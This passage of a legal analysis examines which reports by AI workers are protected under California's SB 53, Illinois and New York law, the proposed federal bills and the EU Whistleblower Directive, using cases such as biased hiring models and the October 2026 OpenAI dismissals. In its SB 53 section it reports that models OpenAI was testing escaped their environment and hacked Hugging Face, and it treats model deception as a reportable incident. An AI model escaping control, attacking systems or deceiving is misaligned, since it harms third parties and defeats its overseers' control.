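Three of the four require harm, so the San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are protected only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison of SB 53 with other laws lists reports made before harm as "not protected". Its reporter asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, whether it protected people who report before harm occurs. He said, "I think it would be before or after."

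The text supports Wiener and the Institute for Law & AI, which treats the danger clause as a way to raise concerns before they turn into harm. That clause refers to catastrophic risk, not to the list of critical safety incidents, and a "foreseeable and material risk" can involve harm that has not happened yet. The list determines which employees are covered and what developers must tell the state, and even the definition of a covered employee refers to the *risk* of incidents. So a covered employee who warns that a model could help kill a thousand people is protected even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

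However, the critics are mostly right about violations. An employee who wants to report that her company hid a critical safety incident will usually have to wait for harm, because most events don't count as incidents until they cause it. If thieves copy a model's weights and do nothing harmful with them, a company that doesn't report the theft has not broken SB 53's reporting rule. The exception is deception by the model, which can count as an incident before any harm occurs.

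This gap became important in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. A covered employee therefore could not have reported a missed disclosure deadline to the attorney general. She could have used the danger clause, since the models had evaded their developer's control, but she would have needed grounds for thinking that something similar could kill dozens of people. Under section 1102.5, any employee could have reported a suspected breach of computer crime law.

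OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. In September Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on whether incident reports should cover loss of control more widely, with recommendations due by 16 November, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Any new reporting duty would also give workers a new violation to report, even if the whistleblower sections stayed the same.

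### A biased hiring model and a harmful chatbot

Suppose a frontier developer sells its model for screening CVs, and a member of its safety team finds that the model marks down women. She can't report this under the danger clause, because rejecting applicants is not one of the three listed acts, lost wages are not deaths or injuries, and the harm comes from thousands of separate decisions rather than one incident. The company also hasn't broken SB 53's transparency rules, which concern catastrophic risk. If SB 53 were the only law, the company could fire her for reporting the bias.

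California still protects her, because section 1107.1 provides that SB 53 does not limit section 1102.5 and that its remedies add to those under other state laws. She can report the suspected discrimination to her manager or a state agency, and so can the engineer on the hiring product who is not a covered employee. Section 1107.1 also expressly preserves the right of employees outside the covered group to report breaches of SB 53 itself. An accountant who discovers that the company misled the state about an incident is therefore protected if she reports it, even though she could not use the danger clause.

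One part of SB 53 does help the safety researcher who reports bias. It bars frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, which include reports of discrimination. This part does not cover the engineer, though section 1102.5 itself already forbids workplace rules and policies that would silence him.

Now suppose the same company runs a chatbot that draws some users into delusions or encourages them to harm themselves. Its logs link 60 serious injuries to the chatbot in one year. That exceeds the threshold of 50, but the injuries come from separate incidents. Encouraging suicide is also a separate crime in California, and SB 53's list includes only murder, assault, extortion and theft. The danger clause therefore doesn't cover the chatbot, and section 1102.5 covers a report about it only if the company has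 probably broken a law.

California has been placing more legal duties on chatbot companies. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only law in the country with these requirements. Once they apply, any employee who learns that her company skipped the assessment will have a violation to report. Employees worried about adult users will have fewer legal duties to cite.

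Employment law has changed less. SB 947, which applies from July 2027, requires a human to check any dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies mainly on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom had vetoed a 2025 version that also covered hiring. Once SB 947 applies, an employee can cite it when reporting that a company fires people based on a model's output without a human check. An employee who reports a biased CV screener must still rely on older discrimination law.

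### Recipients, contracts and remedies

Section 1107.1, again in FindLaw's text, protects a covered employee only if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist, however urgent the danger. Nor does it protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no law to the Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their own incident reports there.

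Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. This probably makes little difference, because the US attorney general is a federal authority and the section separately lets covered employees use the California attorney general's hotline. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI also question whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, which is a more serious doubt. Until a court decides, an employee who wants to brief a senator would be wise to tell a federal agency as well.

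The developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents these disclosures, but it may still use a confidentiality agreement to keep employees from talking to the press. SB 53 does not mention equity, which OpenAI used as leverage in its 2024 exit agreements. Threatening to take back shares from a covered employee who goes to the attorney general would probably count as retaliation, but someone who has already left may not be protected because the section covers "employees".

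Unlike section 1102.5, section 1107.1 has no exception for trade secrets. A covered safety tester who gives the attorney general secret test results may therefore be in a stronger position under the new section, provided the danger is large enough. The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying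 to identify an anonymous reporter, and it may not protect her if she is identified and her report was sincere but poorly grounded.

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either post a notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses the yearly notice must decide which workers are covered. The notice would then be useful evidence for a worker whose employer later denied that she was covered.

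An employee who sues must show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The court can award her legal fees. Luskin criticises the section for not spelling out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, though the Institute for Law & AI assumes that a successful employee could recover damages.

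The most useful remedy may be a temporary court order. A judge can grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the employer's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An order that puts a fired engineer back on the payroll could protect her visa or unvested shares while the case continues, which an award of money years later could not do.

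### From SB 1047 to the final wording

Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required safety plans, shutdown capabilities and outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the experts favoured protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, because this would make companies more accountable.

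By then SB 53 was already in progress as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it in July, and legislators replaced much of its whistleblower wording between 2 and 5 September. The main changes to the danger clause were:

| Version | Who could report a danger | Harm | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risk | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable grave harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crime or similar |
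| SB 53, March 2025 | The same groups | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No single-incident rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Any employee | The same | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, final | Covered employees | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, with danger to public health or safety | A single incident |

SB 1047 was also about catastrophes, so someone reporting a biased hiring model could not have used its danger clause either. The San Francisco Public Press overstates the bill's scope by describing it as covering any risk of serious harm. Since then, the protections have narrowed mainly in who can report and how the harm must arise.

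The March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered contractors and unpaid advisers only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk" of critical harm, but set no such condition for ordinary employees. In September, legislators dropped both groups, and employees now have to meet nearly the same condition.

The March draft might have covered the harmful chatbot. It had no single-incident rule, and it counted almost any serious crime that a model would have committed if it were human, which could include encouraging suicide. The threshold would still have been more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and a court would have had to decide what it means for a model to act with intent. In July the legislature's draft cut the list of crimes to extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy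 and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording that month. Deaths spread over two years might have met that test, but the September amendments removed it.

Legislators made one change in workers' favour in September, lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 victims to more than 50. But they also cut back the duties that workers can report a company for breaching. The July version required companies to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and the final version requires this only if harm results. Legislators also dropped a plan for yearly outside audits from 2030, so workers will not be able to report a company for skipping one.

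Wiener's office would not tell the San Francisco Public Press who had asked for the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 copies the narrow wording, so its danger clause raises the same problems with thresholds and separate incidents. A worker there may not need the clause, because the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. As long as SB 315 leaves that law in force, as SB 53 does with section 1102.5, an Illinois engineer worried about the chatbot has a better claim than her Californian colleague. But she might read about the new AI law, decide that 60 injuries don't qualify, and say nothing.

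Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act relies on section 740, the state's general whistleblower statute, to protect workers who report. Late in 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text taken almost entirely from SB 53, and the bill's sponsors resisted, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI and a political group funded by technology investors had lobbied her to align the bill with California's law.

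New York workers are probably better off without a special whistleblower clause. Section 740 covers contractors and former employees, and it may protect reports of a serious danger to just one person. The chatbot employee could therefore rely on it, and the employee with the biased hiring model could use it to report a violation of discrimination law. Once the RAISE Act applies, either could also report a breach of its rules. California's law is better in one respect, because a covered employee can go straight to the attorney general, while a New Yorker usually has to tell her supervisor first.

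### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The researchers dispute this. The case is a good test of SB 53's rule on who can receive reports because much of the dispute concerns conversations with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

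OpenAI had given METR access to internal records to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports Wang's account that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

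OpenAI says the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once, and it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

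If Korbak's account is correct and California law governs his contract, he probably counts as a covered employee, since he worked on safety and helped investigate a loss of control. He might also have had reasonable cause to believe that what he told METR revealed a catastrophic risk, depending on what he said.

He would still be unprotected, because METR is not a recipient the law covers. It is a private organisation, not the attorney general or a federal authority, and its staff were not OpenAI employees and had no authority over him. Section 1102.5 also limits outside reports to public bodies. Talking to METR was part of his job, but neither section protects a conversation merely because the employer arranged it.

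The March 2025 draft might have protected him. It allowed reports to "another employee" with authority to investigate, and its definition of employee included contractors who assessed the risk. METR could have argued that it was one. The July draft would have done less for him, because it protected outside assessors who wanted to report to the government or the developer, but not a developer's staff who talked to the assessors.

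California's new auditing laws do not close the gap. According to Mondaq, the state will register AI auditors and give some of them credentials. Newsom has asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies. An auditor with state credentials would still be a private body, so an employee who confided in one would have no more protection under section 1107.1 than Korbak had.

The researchers could have a better claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. They wrote in their open letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A board member or senior executive probably counts as a person with authority over them. If a researcher warned an executive about a catastrophic risk, and that warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI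 would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that researcher anyway. A general reference to sensitive information would no longer be enough. Wang's claim would be weaker if the email was the real reason for the dismissal, because opening a message is not a disclosure.

They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Clear rules would reduce the risk of accidental breaches, but they would not make a conversation with METR a protected disclosure. At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The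 FTC is a federal authority, so a covered employee who took the same information there would at least have met the recipient test.

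## What would the proposed federal AI whistleblower bills protect?

Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers, so an engineer's protection still depends heavily on the state she works in. The main attempt to change this is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill tracker LegiPlex lists H.R. 3460 as the identical House version (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

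The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) presents the bill as a response to AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements, which it says discourage disclosures to the federal government. But the bill would apply to anyone engaged in commerce who pays the worker, not just AI companies, and it sets no minimum number of staff or computing threshold. It would therefore protect a nurse who reports her hospital's diagnostic model and an analyst who reports her bank's credit model.

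### What a worker could report

S. 1792 would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a serious danger.

An AI security vulnerability is a security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", by theft or otherwise. The technology must roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the state of the art at the time. Suppose an engineer finds that a supplier's login gives access to the weights of her company's newest model. She could report this before anyone had copied anything, whether or not the lapse broke a law. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company need not report even a completed theft of weights until it causes harm. The federal clause covers only lapses that could let someone acquire leading AI technology, so it would not cover one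 that exposed users' private conversations or a model several generations old.

The breach of federal law can be any violation "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. The law broken doesn't have to mention AI. The employer also doesn't have to be the one who broke it, which matters for companies that sell models to others.

The danger clause covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims. Courts applying the same phrase to federal employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In *Chambers v Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the chief of the US Park Police met the test when she told a newspaper that staff shortages were making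 the places she policed less safe. A report about the chatbot linked to 60 separate injuries, which falls outside SB 53, would probably meet it too.

However, the clause protects employees who disclose a *failure to respond* to a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting those who disclose the danger itself. A tester might discover that a model gives real help in making a pathogen, email her supervisor that afternoon, and be fired the next day. The company's lawyers could argue that she had reported no violation, because the company had not yet failed to respond when she sent the email. A court might well reject this argument, since the bill is plainly meant to encourage internal reports. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York's section 740 does.

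### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence bill amendment with adding contractors, but S. 1792 already included them. The bill protects people only against an employer that pays them, so an unpaid adviser or an outside evaluator paid by another organisation would have no claim against the AI company.

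A worker could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, but not to journalists. This would settle whether an employee can brief a senator, which is unclear under SB 53. The bill doesn't limit "agency" to federal agencies, so a state civil rights office should qualify.

Inside the company, she could report to her supervisor or to anyone "working for the employer" who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act on the misconduct. This wording might have helped Korbak, the OpenAI researcher who said the company fired him over how he communicated with METR. He could have argued that METR's staff were working for OpenAI while they investigated the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could have answered that an independent evaluator doesn't work for the company it evaluates, which seems the better reading. Korbak would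 also have had to show that he was reporting a security vulnerability or an AI violation.

S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so it might not protect a worker who discloses trade secrets. Federal immunity for such disclosures applies when the purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. The bill counts a company's poor response to a danger as an "AI violation", but it doesn't make that response illegal. A tester who gives a regulator secret results about a lawful model might therefore meet the bill's definition and still face an argument that the immunity doesn't cover her. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects.

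### Remedies and a short deadline

A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. She could also get any other remedy the Labor Department or the court thought appropriate. The bill doesn't mention equity, so an engineer who received half her pay in shares would have to argue that the shares count as back pay or that a court should restore them separately.

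The bill would forbid retaliation against former staff in the terms of their "post-employment". That should cover a threat like OpenAI's in 2024 to cancel a departed employee's vested units, if the company made the threat because of a protected report. No contract could waive a worker's rights under the bill or force her into arbitration before she sought relief. A company could still ask departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it in the press.

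A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedure in the aviation whistleblower statute. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and her own bad faith had not caused the delay, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, which may mislead workers. That limit applies to the lawsuit, and a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the aviation statute allows just 90 days. An engineer who relied on the six-year figure and waited six months could probably no longer bring a claim.

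### What the bill would do for reports of discrimination

For workers who report bias, the most valuable part of S. 1792 is its coverage of any violation of federal law, which would close several gaps in the older statutes.

Ruth, who tested a lender's credit model, could report a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even if her employer lent only to small businesses. The engineer whose advertising system hides housing offers from some groups has no claim under Title VII but could report a breach of the Fair Housing Act. An engineer at a hiring-software company could report that customers were breaking Title VII with its product, without first proving that the company itself was liable.

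The phrase "any violation of Federal law" in S. 1792 naturally includes violations of Title VII. The Merit Systems Protection Board has ruled that the federal employees' whistleblower law does not extend to Title VII matters, but that ruling should not change this reading. The Board relied on the structure of that law, which deals with discrimination in a separate provision, and S. 1792 has no such provision.

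The bill's protection would still shrink whenever federal discrimination law narrowed. For example, Ruth's protection would shrink if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau succeeded in ending disparate-impact claims in credit.

Some discrimination breaks only state law. New York, for example, bars landlords from rejecting tenants because they pay with a housing voucher, but the federal Fair Housing Act does not list source of income as a protected characteristic. S. 1792 would protect a worker who reports that a tenant-screening model rejects voucher holders only if she could also link the rejections to race, disability or another characteristic that federal law protects. She could use section 740 in New York.

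If a practice breaks no law, only the danger clause would protect a worker who reports it. A worker would be protected for reporting a triage tool that sends seriously ill patients home, provided the hospital knew and did nothing. The clause would not protect reports about a pricing model that charges poor customers more, because that harm is financial.

The bill's definition of "artificial system" also excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI built into it, and lists word processors and navigation software as examples. Many employers use the same few programs to track job applications, and those programs may now rank candidates too. If a worker reported that the ranking was biased, her employer could argue that the program was a common commercial product and therefore excluded.

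She could make a good case that the ranking model counts as AI even if the program around it does not. The exclusion applies to "artificial systems", but the bill's definition of AI separately includes "a set of techniques, including machine learning". The exclusion matches wording in a 2022 law on federal agencies' own use of AI, where it probably spared officials from cataloguing common software such as word processors. It serves little purpose in a whistleblower law, and deleting it would spare workers from having to argue this point.

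### A face-recognition tool that breaks only state law

Elena works in Georgia for a company that sells face-recognition software to shops. A store chain in Illinois uses it to scan every customer's face and compare the scans with a list of suspected shoplifters, and the software keeps all the scans. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face. Neither the chain nor the software company has done so. Elena tells her manager, then writes to the Illinois attorney general, and her employer fires her.

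If the software is equally accurate for every group and nobody misled customers about it, Elena has no obvious federal violation to report, because Congress has never passed a general law on biometric data. Collecting face scans without consent invades people's privacy, but it doesn't put anyone's health or safety in substantial and specific danger. The scans are not emerging AI technology, so even poor security around them would not be an AI security vulnerability. Elena meets the bill's requirements on who may report and to whom, but the bill doesn't cover what she wants to report.

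An Illinois colleague who made the same report could rely on that state's whistleblower law, which covers breaches of state law. Elena probably couldn't, because she is in Georgia, and Georgia courts do not recognise the exception for dismissals contrary to public policy. A worker in her position has the most to gain from a federal statute, but S. 1792 would not help her.

S. 1792 could protect Elena if one fact were different. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and did so more often in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones. The Commission treated this as an unfair practice under the federal law it enforces. If Elena's tests showed the same pattern, she could reasonably believe that the shops were breaking federal law, and the bill would protect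 her. It would also protect her if the shops had falsely told customers that they did not keep the scans. Before reporting, she would do well to ask a lawyer whether the facts also suggest a federal violation.

Congress could also cover her directly by changing "Federal law" to "Federal, State or local law", as California's section 1102.5 does. Employers could object that the Labor Department would then have to interpret fifty states' statutes. That would be a real burden, though the department would only need to decide whether the worker's belief was reasonable.

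### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Section 113 copies most of S. 1792, including its rules on who can receive reports, its remedies and its coverage of contractors. But it defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. It leaves out S. 1792's danger clause and its protection for reports of security vulnerabilities.

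Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill. Legal 500 quotes him as saying that those who identify "potential threats" must be able to speak up without fear. The definition in his own draft would not protect someone who identified a threat that broke no law.

A cross-reference in section 113 may restore some of this protection. Besides reports of AI violations, the section protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute on federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a court applied it to private workers, the draft would protect a tester who reported a dangerous model, without requiring her to show that the company had failed to respond.

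But the cross-referenced paragraph covers disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. An AI company could argue that its engineer can't make a disclosure "under" a provision that doesn't apply to her. That reading would give the cross-reference very little effect in a law about private employers, and courts usually avoid such readings. Still, an engineer deciding whether to risk her job would have to guess how a judge will read the cross-reference.

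| Subject of the report | S. 1792 | Section 113 of the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal law involving AI | Protected | Protected |
| Breach of state law only | Not protected | Not protected |
| Lawful danger to public health or safety | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unclear |
| Lawful danger to national security | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably not protected |
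| Security lapse that could expose a leading model | Protected | Protected if the lapse breaks federal law |
| Bias in a common office program | Probably protected, but open to dispute | Protected if the bias breaks federal law |

The draft covers office programs slightly better than S. 1792 because it omits the exclusion for common commercial products. If Congress chooses section 113, a worker reporting a biased hiring model would therefore lose no protection, but the safety tester could lose a great deal.

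### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills. They put the safety rules in H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill's main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and submitting to outside review. Protection against retaliation is not among them. The transparency and reporting rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. An employee could presumably use this channel, but those rules would not stop her employer from firing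 her if it found out. The official would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public.

The bill would still give workers more to report if Congress passed it together with S. 1792 or section 113. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had grounds to reasonably believe one had happened. These incidents include any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have broken federal law if it had kept quiet about the Hugging Face hack. An employee could have reported that as an AI violation without having to predict how many people the next escape might kill.

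### How preemption would shrink what workers can report

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can narrow whistleblower laws that protect reports of violations. If Congress cancels a state duty, an employee can no longer report a company for breaching it, even if the state's whistleblower statute is unchanged.

Section 121 of the June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect generally applicable state laws, common-law remedies, or rules on what happens after a company releases a model. Saxena reports that state privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply, and that Trahan's office named two California laws the ban would reach: AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data,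 and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content.

An employee who discovers that her company's training-data summary is false can now report a breach of AB 2013 and rely on section 1102.5. If the ban took effect and Congress created no equivalent duty, she would need another violation to report, such as a false statement to investors or consumers.

The ban would affect reports of bias less, because ordinary discrimination law applies to everyone and rules on how employers use hiring software apply after release. For the same reasons, Elena's Illinois colleague could still report a breach of the biometric law. But a state law that required developers to test a hiring model for bias during training would probably fall under the ban. That matters because people inside a company often find bias at that stage, before any applicant has been rejected or any discriminatory decision made.

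Workers who report catastrophic risks have more at stake. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena. If Congress enacted a matching federal duty, section 1102.5 would cover breaches of that duty just as it covers breaches of SB 53, so workers might lose little from that part of the exchange.

SB 53's own whistleblower sections are harder to replace. California could argue that they regulate how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models. A developer could reply that the sections apply only to frontier developers and belong to a law about building frontier models. If the developer won, covered employees in California would lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and section 113 might not restore it. New Yorkers would keep section 740, which applies to every industry.

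S. 1792 doesn't expressly preempt any state law, so state whistleblower laws should continue to apply alongside it, but it has no clause preserving them. Some employer is likely to argue that the bill overrides state laws, and adding a clause like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law, would remove that argument.

### The case for one national standard

The sponsors justify preemption in section 121 by arguing that AI development affects the national economy and international competitiveness and so needs uniform federal oversight. The White House has made a similar case. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented replacing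 a patchwork of state rules with a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. Both Republicans and Democrats objected to the order, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order can't block states from legislating.

The argument for uniform rules has some merit on training. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily follow different training rules for customers in different states. Uniform rules would also help workers who don't know which state's law applies to them.

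The argument for uniform national rules is much weaker for whistleblower protection. A developer doesn't have to build its model differently because California forbids it to fire a safety tester and Georgia does not. A federal law can also guarantee every worker the same minimum while letting states offer more. If Congress wants to override state safety rules, it could reduce the harm to whistleblowers by protecting workers who report dangers in the same bill and exempting state whistleblower laws from preemption.

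### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a vote if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

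Senators were also negotiating a separate safety bill that month. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This federal duty of care could help whistleblowers a lot, because carelessly releasing a dangerous model might then break federal law, and an employee could report the violation without relying on the danger clause. But nobody had settled what "reasonable" would mean, and Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

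Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Her version would preempt only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal rules. If it passed in that form, workers could still report breaches of stricter state laws.

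The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the final defence bill, so the Grassley and Coons amendment is the most likely way for AI whistleblower protection to pass before the new Congress meets.

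## What can workers report under the EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people, including private-sector workers, who report breaches of EU law in a long list of fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Directive does not protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law. But the AI Act forbids or regulates much that American law does not, so European workers have more violations to report.

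### The list of laws

An EU directive sets goals that member states must achieve through their own laws, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly. Workers therefore rely on the national law that implements the Whistleblower Directive. The Directive sets a minimum, and each state may offer more protection.

The Directive's minimum covers ten fields: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food safety, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. An annex lists the EU laws that count in each field. The Council of the EU (2019), which represents the member states' governments, described the annex as exhaustive when negotiators settled the text. The Directive also covers breaches that harm the EU's budget or its internal market, such as breaches of competition rules.

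Within those fields, a breach includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule, even if they are technically lawful. For example, EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. A company might respond by paying someone to approve 400 automated rejections an hour without opening a file. An employee could report this even if the company's lawyers had found a reading of the rule that allows it.

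The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal breaches, and breaches at other organisations the worker deals with through her job. This last category matters for companies that sell AI, because their customers often break the law.

### Equality law

The annex names none of the EU's equality directives, which forbid discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. According to the Council's note, the negotiators left out the protection of workers, including the treaty article on equal pay and equal treatment of men and women at work, and asked the European Commission to consider extending the Directive later. The final text calls for that assessment by 17 December 2025 and specifically mentions workers' health, safety and working conditions, but not discrimination.

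Whether a worker can report discrimination as such therefore depends on the country. France protects reports of any crime, any breach of a law or regulation, and any threat or harm to the public interest. Discrimination in hiring is a crime there, so a French engineer who reports a biased recruitment tool doesn't need an AI law to be protected. Ireland covers failure to comply with almost any legal obligation, as well as danger to the health or safety of any individual. Irish law is especially important because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin.

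Germany's whistleblower statute is closer to a list, covering crimes, some offences punishable by a fine, and breaches of named laws. The German equal treatment act relies on compensation for victims and carries no fines, so a report that alleges only discrimination will usually fall outside the whistleblower statute.

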